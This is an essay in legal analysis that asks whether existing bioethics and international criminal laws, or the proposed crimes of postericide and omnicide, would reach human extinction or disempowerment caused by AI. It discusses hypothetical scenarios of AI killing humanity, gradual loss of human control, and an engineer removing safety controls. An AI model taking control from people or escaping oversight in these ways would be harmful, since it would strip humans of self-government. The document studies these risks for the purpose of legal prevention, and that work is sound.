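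*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of how humanity could lose control to AI, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour. If AI did that work better, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden takeover. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose influence, and in the worse version they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

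Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that delegating decisions to AI counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost any realistic way of taking those decisions back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. That assumption may be wrong, but one can grant it to test the law.

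Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out falling birth rates, because they are writing about killing. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so that the last people die about 120 years later. Torres thinks this unlikely. A less extreme version would be much slower. If each couple had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the last:

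8 billion ÷ 2¹⁸ ≈ 30,000 people after 18 generations, or about 540 years

Torres cites estimates that a species like ours needs between 150 and 40,000 members to stay genetically viable, so humanity might be in danger by then, though it would have had five centuries to reconsider.

Transformation covers several technologies that the law treats very differently. Some transhumanists hope to become posthumans with far greater intelligence and far longer lives, and some philosophers imagine vast numbers of digital people living in computers.

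### Would everyone call it extinction?

Whether replacement by AI would count as human extinction depends on how "humanity" is defined. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under either definition, humanity might still exist after an AI had killed every member of Homo sapiens.

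The word "species" in the French and Oviedo texts prevents that argument, because nobody can plausibly describe a computer program as a member of the human species. Bioy criticised the word for making a political choice look scientific, but here it has an advantage over the UNESCO declaration's "humanity" and "human family", which could more easily be read to include AI.

Torres divides views about the ethics of extinction into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only if people suffer or die early on the way to it, so there would be nothing wrong with humanity dwindling voluntarily. Torres mostly holds this view and doubts the arguments that superintelligence is likely to kill us. On *further-loss views*, the absence of humans would be bad in itself, because it would end art, science and all future lives. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took this view, writing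 that a universal refusal to have children "would be the greatest of conceivable crimes".

*Pro-extinctionists* think a world without humans would be better. Most, like the philosopher David Benatar, reject killing and would welcome only a voluntary end. But the Gaia Liberation Front has called for exterminating humanity with engineered pathogens. Transhumanists usually fear extinction because it would prevent us from becoming posthuman. But Torres notes that if "human" means Homo sapiens, those who want posthumans to replace us may be pro-extinctionists too.

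Nearly everyone in these groups condemns the killing scenario, so a law against it doesn't have to rest on a particular philosophy. Legislators would have to take sides to outlaw humanity's dwindling or transformation, as they did when they banned cloning even when everyone involved consents.

### How the texts apply

A law can fail to cover a scenario in five ways. It may protect a different object, forbid a different act, require a state of mind the accused lacked, bind someone other than the accused, or leave no court able to hear the case. The table gives the main reason for each result.

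| Text | Killing | Loss of control | Dwindling | Transformation | Who must obey, and which court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penal Code, article 214-1 (eugenics)** | No: killing everyone selects nobody | No: no eugenic act | No: nobody organises a selection | Possibly, for organised gene editing | People and companies; French criminal courts |
| **Penal Code, article 214-2 (cloning)** | No: different act | No: different act | No: different act | Only if the successors are clones | People and companies; French criminal courts |
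| **Civil Code, article 16-4** | Arguably | Probably not: the species stays intact | Probably not: no unlawful act to stop | Yes for heritable editing; doubtful for implants and uploads | Everyone subject to French law; French civil courts |
| **Oviedo Convention, article 13** | No: different act | No: different act | No: different act | Yes for heritable or non-medical gene editing; no for implants and uploads | 31 states; mainly national courts |
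| **UNESCO declaration** | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Rejects cloning; urges caution on germline changes | Governments, as guidance; no court |
| **National bans on gene-edited babies** | No: different act | No: different act | No: different act | Yes, for edited embryos only | Mainly doctors and scientists; national criminal courts |
| **Bans on human–animal mixtures** | No: different act | No: different act | No: different act | Only if the successors are part animal | Mainly scientists; national courts |
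| **Rome Statute, extermination** | Yes, if people attack civilians and mean to kill; no for accidents or AI acting alone | Not unless someone plans mass deaths | No: nobody kills | Not unless mass killing forms part of an attack | Individuals; national courts or the International Criminal Court |

Most of the genetic laws would not reach the displacement of humanity by AI, because they forbid particular things that people do to embryos, cells or genes. A company that trains an AI model does none of these things.

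### Article 214-1 and a falling population

Suppose birth rates in France collapse because most young people prefer AI companions to human partners. One company sells nearly all the companions, and its managers know what is happening to the population. Could a prosecutor charge the company with eugenics?

The charge would fail on both parts of the offence. The practice is not eugenic, because the company wants to gain subscribers, not to improve anyone's genes. It also does not organise a selection, because the company sells to anyone who will pay and its customers decide for themselves whether to have children.

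An open campaign for human extinction would not be a crime under this article either. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks everybody to stop having children, so it does not select among people. The related ban on propaganda covers only eugenics and cloning.

The answer might change if the campaigners organised a programme to stop only people with hereditary illnesses from having children. So a crime against the human species might cover a scheme to reduce births in one group, but not one that would end the species. There is some logic to this, because Article 214-1 makes most sense as a defence of equality, and a request that treats everyone alike does not rank anyone. To criminalise population decline itself, Parliament would have to punish people for not having children, which would be a far more serious attack on their freedom than anything in the current law.

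### Article 13 and an upload

Anna, the woman in Lyon whose brain a technician scans and copies, is an easier case. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention restricts interventions "seeking to modify the human genome". The technician may destroy Anna's brain while scanning it, but does not try to change her DNA. Article 13 also forbids changes to a descendant's genome, but this would not cover the upload even if a court accepted it as her descendant, because an upload has no genome.

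A lawyer could argue for a broader reading by citing the treaty's purpose and its preamble's mention of the human species. But judges use a treaty's purpose to choose between possible meanings of its words, and "mind" is not a possible meaning of "genome".

Other parts of the Convention might still protect Anna. If the scan is research, article 16 requires that its risks to her not be disproportionate to its potential benefits. A scan certain to kill a healthy woman would be very hard to justify on that basis. But that rule protects her as a patient, and it would not help if the technician waited until she had died naturally.

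Article 13 also does not cover brain implants, because they do not modify the genome. For the same reason, it would not prohibit replacing an athlete's body with a machine, even though it prohibits a doctor from editing her muscle cells.

### A developer who foresaw the risk

Suppose the head of an AI company believes a new system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. She hopes it will not, and releases it. Nearly everyone dies, and the surviving judges try her for extermination, a crime against humanity under the Rome Statute.

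British regulations set out the official elements of extermination, a crime against humanity under Article 7(1)(b). The prosecution must show that the accused killed one or more people, and that the killing was, or was part of, a mass killing of civilians. It must also show the attack on civilians that every crime against humanity requires. Killing can include imposing conditions of life "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population".

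The mass killing is easy to prove. It is harder to prove that the person who released the AI system, rather than the system itself, killed anyone, although a court might treat the release as the cause. The mental element is even harder to prove. Under article 30 of the *Rome Statute* (reproduced by Public.Law), a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

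The court's judges have disagreed about how much certainty this requires, as Porro (2017) explains in *ICC Statute Article 30(2)(b)*, a lecture for the training service Lexsitus. In 2007, at an early stage of the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, judges held that accepting a risk could be enough, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. They could infer acceptance from the accused's decision to go ahead if the risk was substantial, but if it was low, the accused must have clearly or expressly accepted the result.

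Other judges rejected this in 2009, in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, and required the crime to be the almost inevitable outcome. *Dolus Eventualis and the Rome Statute without it?* (2009) argues that accepted risk should count, but the 2014 appeal judgment in Lubanga's case settled on "virtual certainty". On extermination, a commentary by the Case Matrix Network notes that article 30 does not include recklessness or gross negligence.

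The developer might be guilty under the 2007 reading but is not under the current one, because a 10 per cent chance is nowhere near virtual certainty. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in ten for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95 per cent for human annihilation. A developer who shared Yudkowsky's estimate and carried on would be at much greater risk of conviction. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, so she could say that her estimate was only a guess.

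The AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, says that according to its developers, superintelligence has "a significant chance to cause human extinction". A developer's statement to that effect would be good evidence that she knew of the risk, but not that she thought the deaths virtually certain.

Returning to the 2007 reading would not be enough to convict her, because the crime still requires an attack on a civilian population in line with the policy of a state or organisation, and launching a dangerous product is not an attack. The same problem arises in Critch and Tsimerman's story about starvation, where nobody calculates that the solar panels will destroy a population.

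In the pathogen story, by contrast, the company's leaders adopt a policy, attack civilians and mean to kill them. In 2010 a majority of the judges in a Kenyan case at the International Criminal Court held that an "organisation" need not resemble a state, so a large robotics company might qualify. The court could try the executives but not the company. When states drafted the Rome Statute, France proposed giving the court power over companies, but the proposal failed. The court also cannot try an AI system, so a killing that AI planned without human help would have no defendant.

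According to *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity*, intentionally destroying humanity is distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity. The crime of extermination already covers many such acts, though they may well be a distinct wrong. Extermination can also be genocide if the killers target a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law. The larger gap in the law concerns people who knowingly risk everyone's lives without intending to destroy humanity.

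Ordinary French criminal law covers some of that gap, but with modest penalties. Involuntary homicide carries up to five years in prison if the offender deliberately broke a specific safety rule. Exposing others to an immediate risk of death in that way carries up to one year, even if nobody dies. By comparison, a doctor who clones a healthy child faces up to thirty years. The endangerment offence is more useful against extinction than involuntary homicide because it allows a trial before anyone dies. But it applies only where a statute or regulation already sets a specific safety duty, and a developer could argue that a danger some months away is not immediate.

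### How far could Article 16-4 stretch?

Article 16-4 opens with the broadest sentence in any of these laws: "No one may harm the integrity of the human species" (French Business Law's translation). Because it is a civil rule, courts don't have to construe it strictly, as they must with criminal laws.

Suppose an association asked a French court to apply Article 16-4 of the Civil Code to humanity's loss of control to AI. Its lawyers would first point out that the article's opening sentence, "No one may harm the integrity of the human species," binds everyone and names no technique. The next three sentences already cover eugenics, cloning and heritable genetic changes, so the lawyers would argue that the first must prohibit something more, or Parliament would have had no reason to write it. They would also argue that a species is more than its DNA, and that the human species would no longer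 be whole if machines made all its important decisions.

The companies on the other side would argue from the article's context. It is in a chapter on respect for the human body, and the 1994 law that created it also had respect for the human body in its title. Every specific rule in the article concerns genes or reproduction, including the ban on cloning that Parliament added in 2004. French statutes often open with a general principle and then apply it, so the first sentence can state the principle behind the specific rules without prohibiting anything beyond them. The link the Constitutional Council drew between the species and personal dignity also supports this narrower reading.

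The companies have the better argument. "Integrity" is also the wrong word for what people would lose. The UN Charter distinguishes integrity from independence when it forbids force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Humans who lost control to AI would lose something like their independence, but the species would remain biologically whole.

The broad reading is much more natural in the killing scenario, because a species that no longer exists has no integrity left. A judge could accept this without ruling on machines that govern us. But murder is already illegal, so the broad reading would mainly help someone trying to stop a dangerous project before anyone had died.

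A French civil court that accepted such a claim could halt work at a laboratory, declare a contract void or award damages to someone who had suffered loss. In urgent cases, judges can order measures to prevent imminent harm or stop a plainly unlawful disturbance, and can fine a defendant for each day of disobedience. Article 16-9 makes the rules in this chapter matters of public policy, which should allow the public prosecutor to bring a case without an individual victim. However, Article 16-2, which gives judges special powers to enforce the chapter, mentions harm to the human body but not to the species.

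These powers are poorly suited to a gradual loss of control. Thousands of firms would each replace a few managers, and each replacement would be lawful and probably harmless by itself. A court order binds only the parties to the case, and no judge could order a whole economy to keep relying on people.

### Laws written for AI

Legislators have begun to regulate AI directly. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) lists the European Union's AI Act, a Council of Europe convention on AI, and recommendations from UNESCO and the UN General Assembly. These are more relevant to displacement by AI than any law about genes. The AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and UNESCO's recommendation says that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility.

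*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticizes existing initiatives for dealing with consumer safety, privacy and similar matters but not with extinction. That is slightly too harsh, because the preamble to the AI Act mentions control problems among the risks of the most capable models. But the Act mostly regulates one system or model at a time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system do what its designers intend would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because the harm comes from the incentives of whole economies and states.

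*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also asks whether international law already obliges states to regulate the danger. The right to life is a promising basis for such a duty. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible after methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed people living nearby, because the authorities had known of the danger and had not acted. In a similar case about AI, the parties would dispute how real the danger is. And because the right protects people's lives, it would do little to stop humanity from dwindling in number or losing control while living in comfort.

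### Do the reasons behind the genetic laws apply to AI?

The reasons for these laws might apply to replacement by AI even where their texts don't. If so, legislators could argue for regulating AI at least as strictly as embryo editing.

The principle that nobody may decide for everyone, which George Annas and his colleagues used against gene editing, is a stronger objection to dangerous AI, because a system that might kill everyone plainly threatens strangers. Their comparison with a lethal virus also suits a reckless AI developer better than a genetic engineer. Suppose that the developer thinks the chance of killing everyone is only one in a million:

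8 billion people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Few legal systems would let a company accept the risk of displacement by AI on other people's behalf without permission. This principle is less helpful against a gradual loss of control, because each firm decides for itself and nobody chooses the combined result. It does not apply at all if the population dwindles because people freely choose to have fewer children.

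Irreversibility is also a better argument about AI than about gene editing, at least if AI kills everyone. A single edit will probably die out, whereas nobody can undo extinction. It is less clear that a loss of control would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues think it could become effectively irreversible, but Sienicki and Sienicki make permanence part of the definition, which requires showing that people could no longer regain control through votes, laws or purchases. A gradual decline in population would remain reversible for centuries. A defender of AI could fairly reply that we know what embryo editing does to a genome, while the route from today's AI to human extinction is disputed. That dispute affects how much precaution is justified, but a small chance of a permanent loss can still be a good reason for safety rules.

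The argument from equality covers some forms of displacement by AI but not others. Delmas-Marty and Fukuyama feared that biotechnology would create a class of superior people. AI could give one class similar superiority without editing anyone's genes, if a few owners controlled systems that did all the work and commanded the police. The argument would then apply to AI at least as strongly as to enhancement. But if the AI systems themselves were in control, humans might all be equally powerless. They would still have good reason to object, but to their subjection rather than to inequality.

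The idea of membership in the human family hardly applies to AI systems. The UNESCO declaration addresses the concern that genetics might lead people to deny that someone belongs. Building a machine does not exclude any human from the family, and the machine is not a member whose status is in doubt. The exceptions are uploads and heavily modified people, whose membership could be questioned. Bernard Williams defended another version of the argument, based on loyalty, when he asked whose side we are on. Prince Harry expressed much the same idea when he signed a statement on superintelligence, writing, "The future of AI should serve humanity, not replace it." Such loyalty can justify caring about our own survival, but it does not come from the genetic laws.

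A French judge might object to the analogy because replacement by AI would not alter the human genome. If people died out peacefully, they could leave behind a complete database of unedited human DNA. On this view, the genetic laws govern how people create other people, and AI is a separate subject.

One reply is that it would be strange for a law to protect the human genome but not cover the end of the species that carries it, since anyone who forbids altering something would also object to its destruction. UNESCO's declaration on the human genome calls the genome a heritage, which implies that there will be people to inherit it.

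The reply is right about the values behind these laws, but it doesn't prove that the laws contain a hidden rule about extinction. Legislators wrote bioethics statutes to cover embryos because other laws didn't, and they had no need to mention mass killing, which was already illegal. The comparison with the picture also works only where AI would destroy what the genetic laws protect. Killing everyone would destroy the gene pool, and a gradual decline in population would eventually do the same. A loss of control to AI would leave the genes of eight billion people untouched, so the case against it has to rest on freedom and self-government.

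## What new offences have been proposed for ending or endangering humanity?

Scholars have proposed two new international crimes. Postericide would be intentionally or recklessly putting humanity in danger of near extinction, and omnicide would be deliberately destroying humanity. Only postericide would cover a developer who recklessly risks everyone's lives while hoping to avoid disaster. No state appears to have adopted either crime.

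### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon defines postericide as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity." A prosecutor would have to prove both a dangerous act and intent or recklessness.

The act is creating or worsening what McKinnon calls an extinction mechanism, a process that would wipe out Homo sapiens if it continued. In one imagined case, a company cools an overheated planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Governments are slow to give up fossil fuels, the company collapses in a financial crash, and the spraying stops. Temperatures then rise rapidly to a level that could end civilisation. Near extinction can mean that too few people are left to reproduce reliably, or that everyone is about to die, for example because a physics experiment will create a black hole tomorrow.

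The proposed offence requires intention or recklessness. A person is reckless if she imposes a danger on others knowing that she has no right to. McKinnon writes that every existing international crime requires intention. This is slightly overstated, because under the Rome Statute a military commander can be guilty of his troops' crimes if he should have known about them. Accepting recklessness as sufficient would still be a large change.

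The crime McKinnon proposes does not require anyone to die. She compares it to drunk driving, which is illegal even if the driver gets home safely. The prosecutor only has to show that the driver had too much alcohol in his blood, because driving in that state is a dangerous type of act. McKinnon finds no precedent in international law for a crime of endangerment, but the Rome Statute contains at least a small one. It makes it a war crime to subject people in enemy hands to unjustified scientific experiments that seriously endanger their health.

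The comparison with drunk driving has a weakness. Legislators can set an alcohol limit using data on how often drivers with different blood alcohol levels kill someone. They have no such data for extinction, so they would have to rely on theory to decide which acts are dangerous enough to criminalise.

### Why McKinnon wants an international crime

McKinnon does not base the offence on the idea that extinction would be bad in itself. She considers several arguments for that idea, including the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent, partly because of everything that future people could have experienced and discovered. She allows that some of these arguments may be right, but doubts that international criminal law exists to protect the progress of knowledge. Her own argument is about the people in danger:

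1. People can enjoy their rights only if they have security, meaning reliable protection from threats such as violence and hunger, now and in the future.
2. An extinction mechanism destroys that security across the world, for people alive now and for those born later.
3. International criminal law exists to protect basic rights from widespread or systematic violations, and to express humanity's condemnation of the worst wrongs.
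4. So intentionally or recklessly creating such a mechanism should be an international crime.

The second step holds even for a danger that nobody notices. A family living below a cracked dam is insecure however well it sleeps.

The third step is more controversial. The philosopher Larry May thinks that a crime generally harms humanity as a whole only if its victims suffer because they belong to a group, such as a religion. An act that threatened everyone alike would not qualify, and McKinnon rejects this part of his theory. She is right, because it would be absurd if killing one people were an international crime but killing every people were not. She prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman that widespread violations of basic rights are enough.

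A state could also criminalise postericide in its own law. The best reason to have an international court as well is that a government that profits from a dangerous project may not prosecute the people running it.

### Omnicide

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, with its own convention. It treats omnicide as distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and the existing definitions support this. Humanity is not one of the groups that the law of genocide protects, and someone who wants everybody dead may not care about any of those groups. A lone biologist who released a pathogen would probably not commit a crime against humanity, because the attack would not be part of a state's or organisation's policy.

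The two crimes also protect different things. Le Bris explains that crimes against humanity protect the unity of humankind and the safety of each of its parts, but not its continued existence as such.

The proposal describes the convention as urgent because of dual-use technology, which people can use for good or harm. The same laboratory methods can help to make a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. During the Cold War only a few governments could have threatened civilisation, but new tools could give many more states and private groups that power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each group able to destroy humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one of them tries is then:

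- **10 groups:** 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 per cent a year
- **1,000 groups:** 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent a year

A prison sentence would hardly deter someone who wants to die along with everyone else. The offence could still be useful, because it would let police arrest people before they acted, and a convention could oblige states to extradite suspects and control dangerous materials.

| | Postericide | Omnicide |
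|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | Intention or recklessness | Intention to destroy humanity |
| **Outcome** | None needed, because creating the danger is the crime | The destruction of humanity, though a workable law would also have to punish attempts |
| **Threshold of risk** | A significant likelihood, with no exact figure | None, because the aim matters and not the odds |
| **Who can be charged** | Individuals, including those responsible for what a company or state does | Individuals, including people acting alone; the convention could add companies |

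### A laboratory with a 5 per cent risk

Suppose a laboratory asks its staff how likely its next AI system is to cause human extinction. Their average answer is 5 per cent. The director reads the result, orders training to go ahead, and prepares to release the system.

She has not committed omnicide, because she doesn't want anyone to die and a 5 per cent chance is far below the virtual certainty that the International Criminal Court (ICC) treats as intention. The answer would be different for an engineer who secretly removed the safety controls because he wanted the system to kill everyone.

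A charge of postericide is much stronger, because the survey shows that she knew about the danger. It is harder to establish whether she has created an extinction mechanism. McKinnon uses the philosopher Henry Shue's test for when a danger is serious enough that its exact probability doesn't matter. The possible losses must be massive, and preventing them must not cost too much. There must also be a significant chance of the losses, because people understand how they would happen and the conditions for them are building up.

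Global warming fits this test well, but AI fits it less well. McKinnon lists AI among the technological dangers for which we have far less evidence and theory. The director's lawyer could argue that nobody understands how the system would kill everyone.

The prosecutor's best reply is that Shue's test only tells us when we can ignore exact probabilities. It doesn't make a poorly understood danger acceptable, and here the laboratory has its own figure:

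8 billion people × 5% = 400 million expected deaths

A court that accepted this reply could convict the director. It would then have to consider whether the engineers were guilty too, since they had also put the risk at 5 per cent and kept working. After such a trial, laboratories would avoid asking their staff to estimate the risk. McKinnon acknowledges that people might similarly go to great lengths to hide what they are doing, and so make the danger worse. Legislation could reduce this problem by requiring laboratories to assess the risk and punishing those that don't.

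### What states may already have to do

Even without a new offence, a government might have to stop a laboratory from developing AI that may cause human extinction. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Michigan Journal of International Law), Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that states already have a duty to regulate such AI. The duty would fall on the government of the country where the laboratory operates. International human rights law does not yet bind companies directly.

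The argument combines two legal rules. The first is the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to the environment. It bars states from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible threats. Treaties and courts have since applied similar reasoning to food safety, chemicals and public health.

The second is the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this right as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats. A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Druzin and his colleagues conclude that states must assess the risks of AI, license and supervise dangerous work, and prosecute those responsible if an AI system carries out an attack that does not cause human extinction.

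Their argument does not depend on the 5 per cent figure. They accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, and argue that states must act on credible signs of danger without waiting for proof. Critics answer that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger is speculative. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, probably the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability.

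The legal authorities are more divided. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told states to take a precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the oceans. But in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. The European Court of Human Rights has also required a "real and immediate" risk in cases about police protection.

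One decision the article cites is less helpful than it seems. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee considered whether Australia had failed to protect Torres Strait islanders, whose homes might become uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years as the sea rose. The Committee was willing to look that far ahead, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time to act. A government accused of neglecting AI could also argue that there was still time to act.

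There is a fairly good case that a government has a duty to assess and supervise the laboratory, because supervision is a light burden, but a weaker case that it has a duty to stop the laboratory's work. Druzin and his colleagues think developers should have to prove that their systems are safe before selling them, but they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support.

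Enforcement would also be difficult. Most leading AI laboratories are in China and the United States. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, and the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. The right to life also binds states under customary international law, but a claimant would still need a court able to hear the case.

### If nobody is left to hold a trial

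Omnicide would leave no one to judge it, so a useful law has to apply before it happens. French law takes this approach to cloning. It punishes people who join a group to prepare it, once a concrete act shows the preparation. A similar rule would let police arrest the members of a doomsday cult as soon as they bought equipment to make a pathogen.

That rule would not cover the laboratory's director, because a conspiracy requires a shared aim and nobody there aims at extinction. She could be prosecuted for postericide, because that offence covers creating the danger of extinction.

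Civil law has the same difficulty, since no company can compensate people killed in a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay some of this liability earlier, while there are still people to compensate.

Laws that apply before any harm is done should also give people a reason to stop. Under the Rome Statute, someone who completely and voluntarily abandons an attempted crime is not liable for the attempt. A director who shuts down her AI system before releasing it should have a similar defence.

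### Disputed probabilities

The director could say that other experts put the risk far below 5 per cent. Even if her staff had overstated it a thousandfold, the expected death toll would be 400,000, far more than any company may risk. But to be fair to the accused, a criminal law must also make clear in advance what it forbids.

The campaign to make ecocide, or severe destruction of the environment, a crime faces the same problem. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* notes that a legal definition needs clear rules on gravity and intent. In 2021 a panel of twelve experts drafted the leading definition, which is quoted in *Vanuatu’s Proposal to Make Ecocide a Crime Under International Law* (2025). It covers unlawful or wanton acts by people who know that there is a "substantial likelihood" of severe damage that is either widespread or long-term, but it sets no minimum probability,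 so it is unclear whether a 5 per cent chance would count.

Legislators could avoid arguing about percentages by making it a crime to train the most powerful systems without a licence. As with a drink-driving limit, a prosecutor could prove the offence without showing how dangerous the particular system was. But a developer might then go to prison for a system that endangered nobody, and a thirty-year sentence would be much too harsh for that.

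### The limits of the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries individuals, not companies. McKinnon accepts this and points out that most international crimes already involve groups, so judges have experience deciding which individuals are responsible. Under the Rome Statute, they can also convict civilian superiors who consciously ignored clear information about their subordinates' crimes. A national law could punish the company too, as French law does for crimes against the human species.

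Territorial jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle. The United States and China have not joined the court, which can normally try their citizens only for crimes committed in a member state. In a case about Myanmar, the judges held that it is enough for part of the crime to take place in a member state. Deaths in France might therefore allow the court to try people who worked at a laboratory in California. But postericide would be complete before anyone died, so the whole crime might take place in California. Making it a crime to endanger humanity allows a trial while people are still alive to hold one, but it may leave the court without jurisdiction.

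Adding a crime to the Rome Statute is also slow. According to Le Bris, the UN's International Law Commission proposed in the 1980s to treat grave environmental damage as a crime against humanity, then proposed making it a separate crime, and finally dropped the idea. On 9 September 2024, Fiji, Samoa and Vanuatu formally proposed adding ecocide to the statute (*Ecocide as the Fifth International Crime*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). More than a year later, *Filling the Gap* (Suslu, 2025) still discussed it as a proposal. *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime* (Mackintosh, 2021) dates the last new international offence to the years after the Second World War.

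States could adopt a new offence more quickly without amending the Rome Statute. A state could put postericide into its national law, as Russia, Ukraine, Georgia and other former Soviet states did with ecocide after the Commission had abandoned it. The omnicide proposal would use a separate treaty.

States are also negotiating a convention on crimes against humanity, and they can propose changes throughout the talks (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Global Accountability Network's *Mass Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity* (2026) proposes widening that category, but the wider version might not cover someone who risks everyone's lives without attacking anybody. Ecocide would be a better precedent for postericide, because ecocide is defined to cover people who knowingly create a danger as well as those who cause damage.

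### Replacement without death or coercion

Neither new crime would cover a peaceful loss of control to AI, because nobody destroys humanity and there is no extinction mechanism.

McKinnon notes that a tyrannical world government could also ruin human security for generations. Her reasons would therefore apply to people suffering under AI rulers, although her definition of postericide would not. The definition might not cover a future in which the only humans left were a few thousand in a reserve run by a benign AI, because she thinks a tiny population is not near extinction if such a system can reliably keep it reproducing.

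A falling birth rate is a harder case. McKinnon imagines that the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement persuades most people to stop having children, which brings humanity near extinction within a century. She resists the conclusion that these people violate anyone's rights, because it would imply that they had a duty to have children. But a campaigner who persuades them does intend near extinction, so a literal reading of the offence might cover him. He could answer that McKinnon is concerned only with wrongful conduct and that peaceful persuasion is not wrongful. A drafter should write an explicit exception for peaceful persuasion into the offence.

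To cover peaceful replacement by AI, the drafter would have to add several things:

- **A protected interest other than life**, such as people's power to govern themselves.
- **A definition of humanity** that settles whether uploads and heavily modified descendants count. Without one, a defendant could claim that humanity lives on in them.
- **A forbidden act**, such as making it impossible for a people to take back control of its government from an AI system.
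- **A rule on consent**, stating who, if anyone, may agree to this on behalf of everybody else, including people not yet born.

An offence with these elements would cover a general who gave an AI permanent command of the army and locked out his successors. It would not cover a gradual loss of control caused by many companies' decisions, because no single company would have made anything impossible. Extending the offence to every small contribution would make ordinary business decisions international crimes.

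A liberal critic would object that the people concerned may have agreed. Voters already leave interest rates to central bankers, and a majority might sincerely prefer to be governed by an AI. Imprisoning officials for carrying out those wishes would impose the legislators' idea of a good human life on the voters. The same objection applies to punishing people who choose to upload their minds or to have no children. The critic would also worry that a government could use a vague crime of endangering humanity's future against its opponents.

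The objection is much weaker against a law that protects only the power to reverse the decision. An irreversible decision would deny people who voted against the AI government, and children who never had a vote, the chance to win a later vote. Democracies normally guarantee that chance, and liberals have good reason to defend it. But the law would not help a people that gave up control slowly, kept the right to take it back and never used it.
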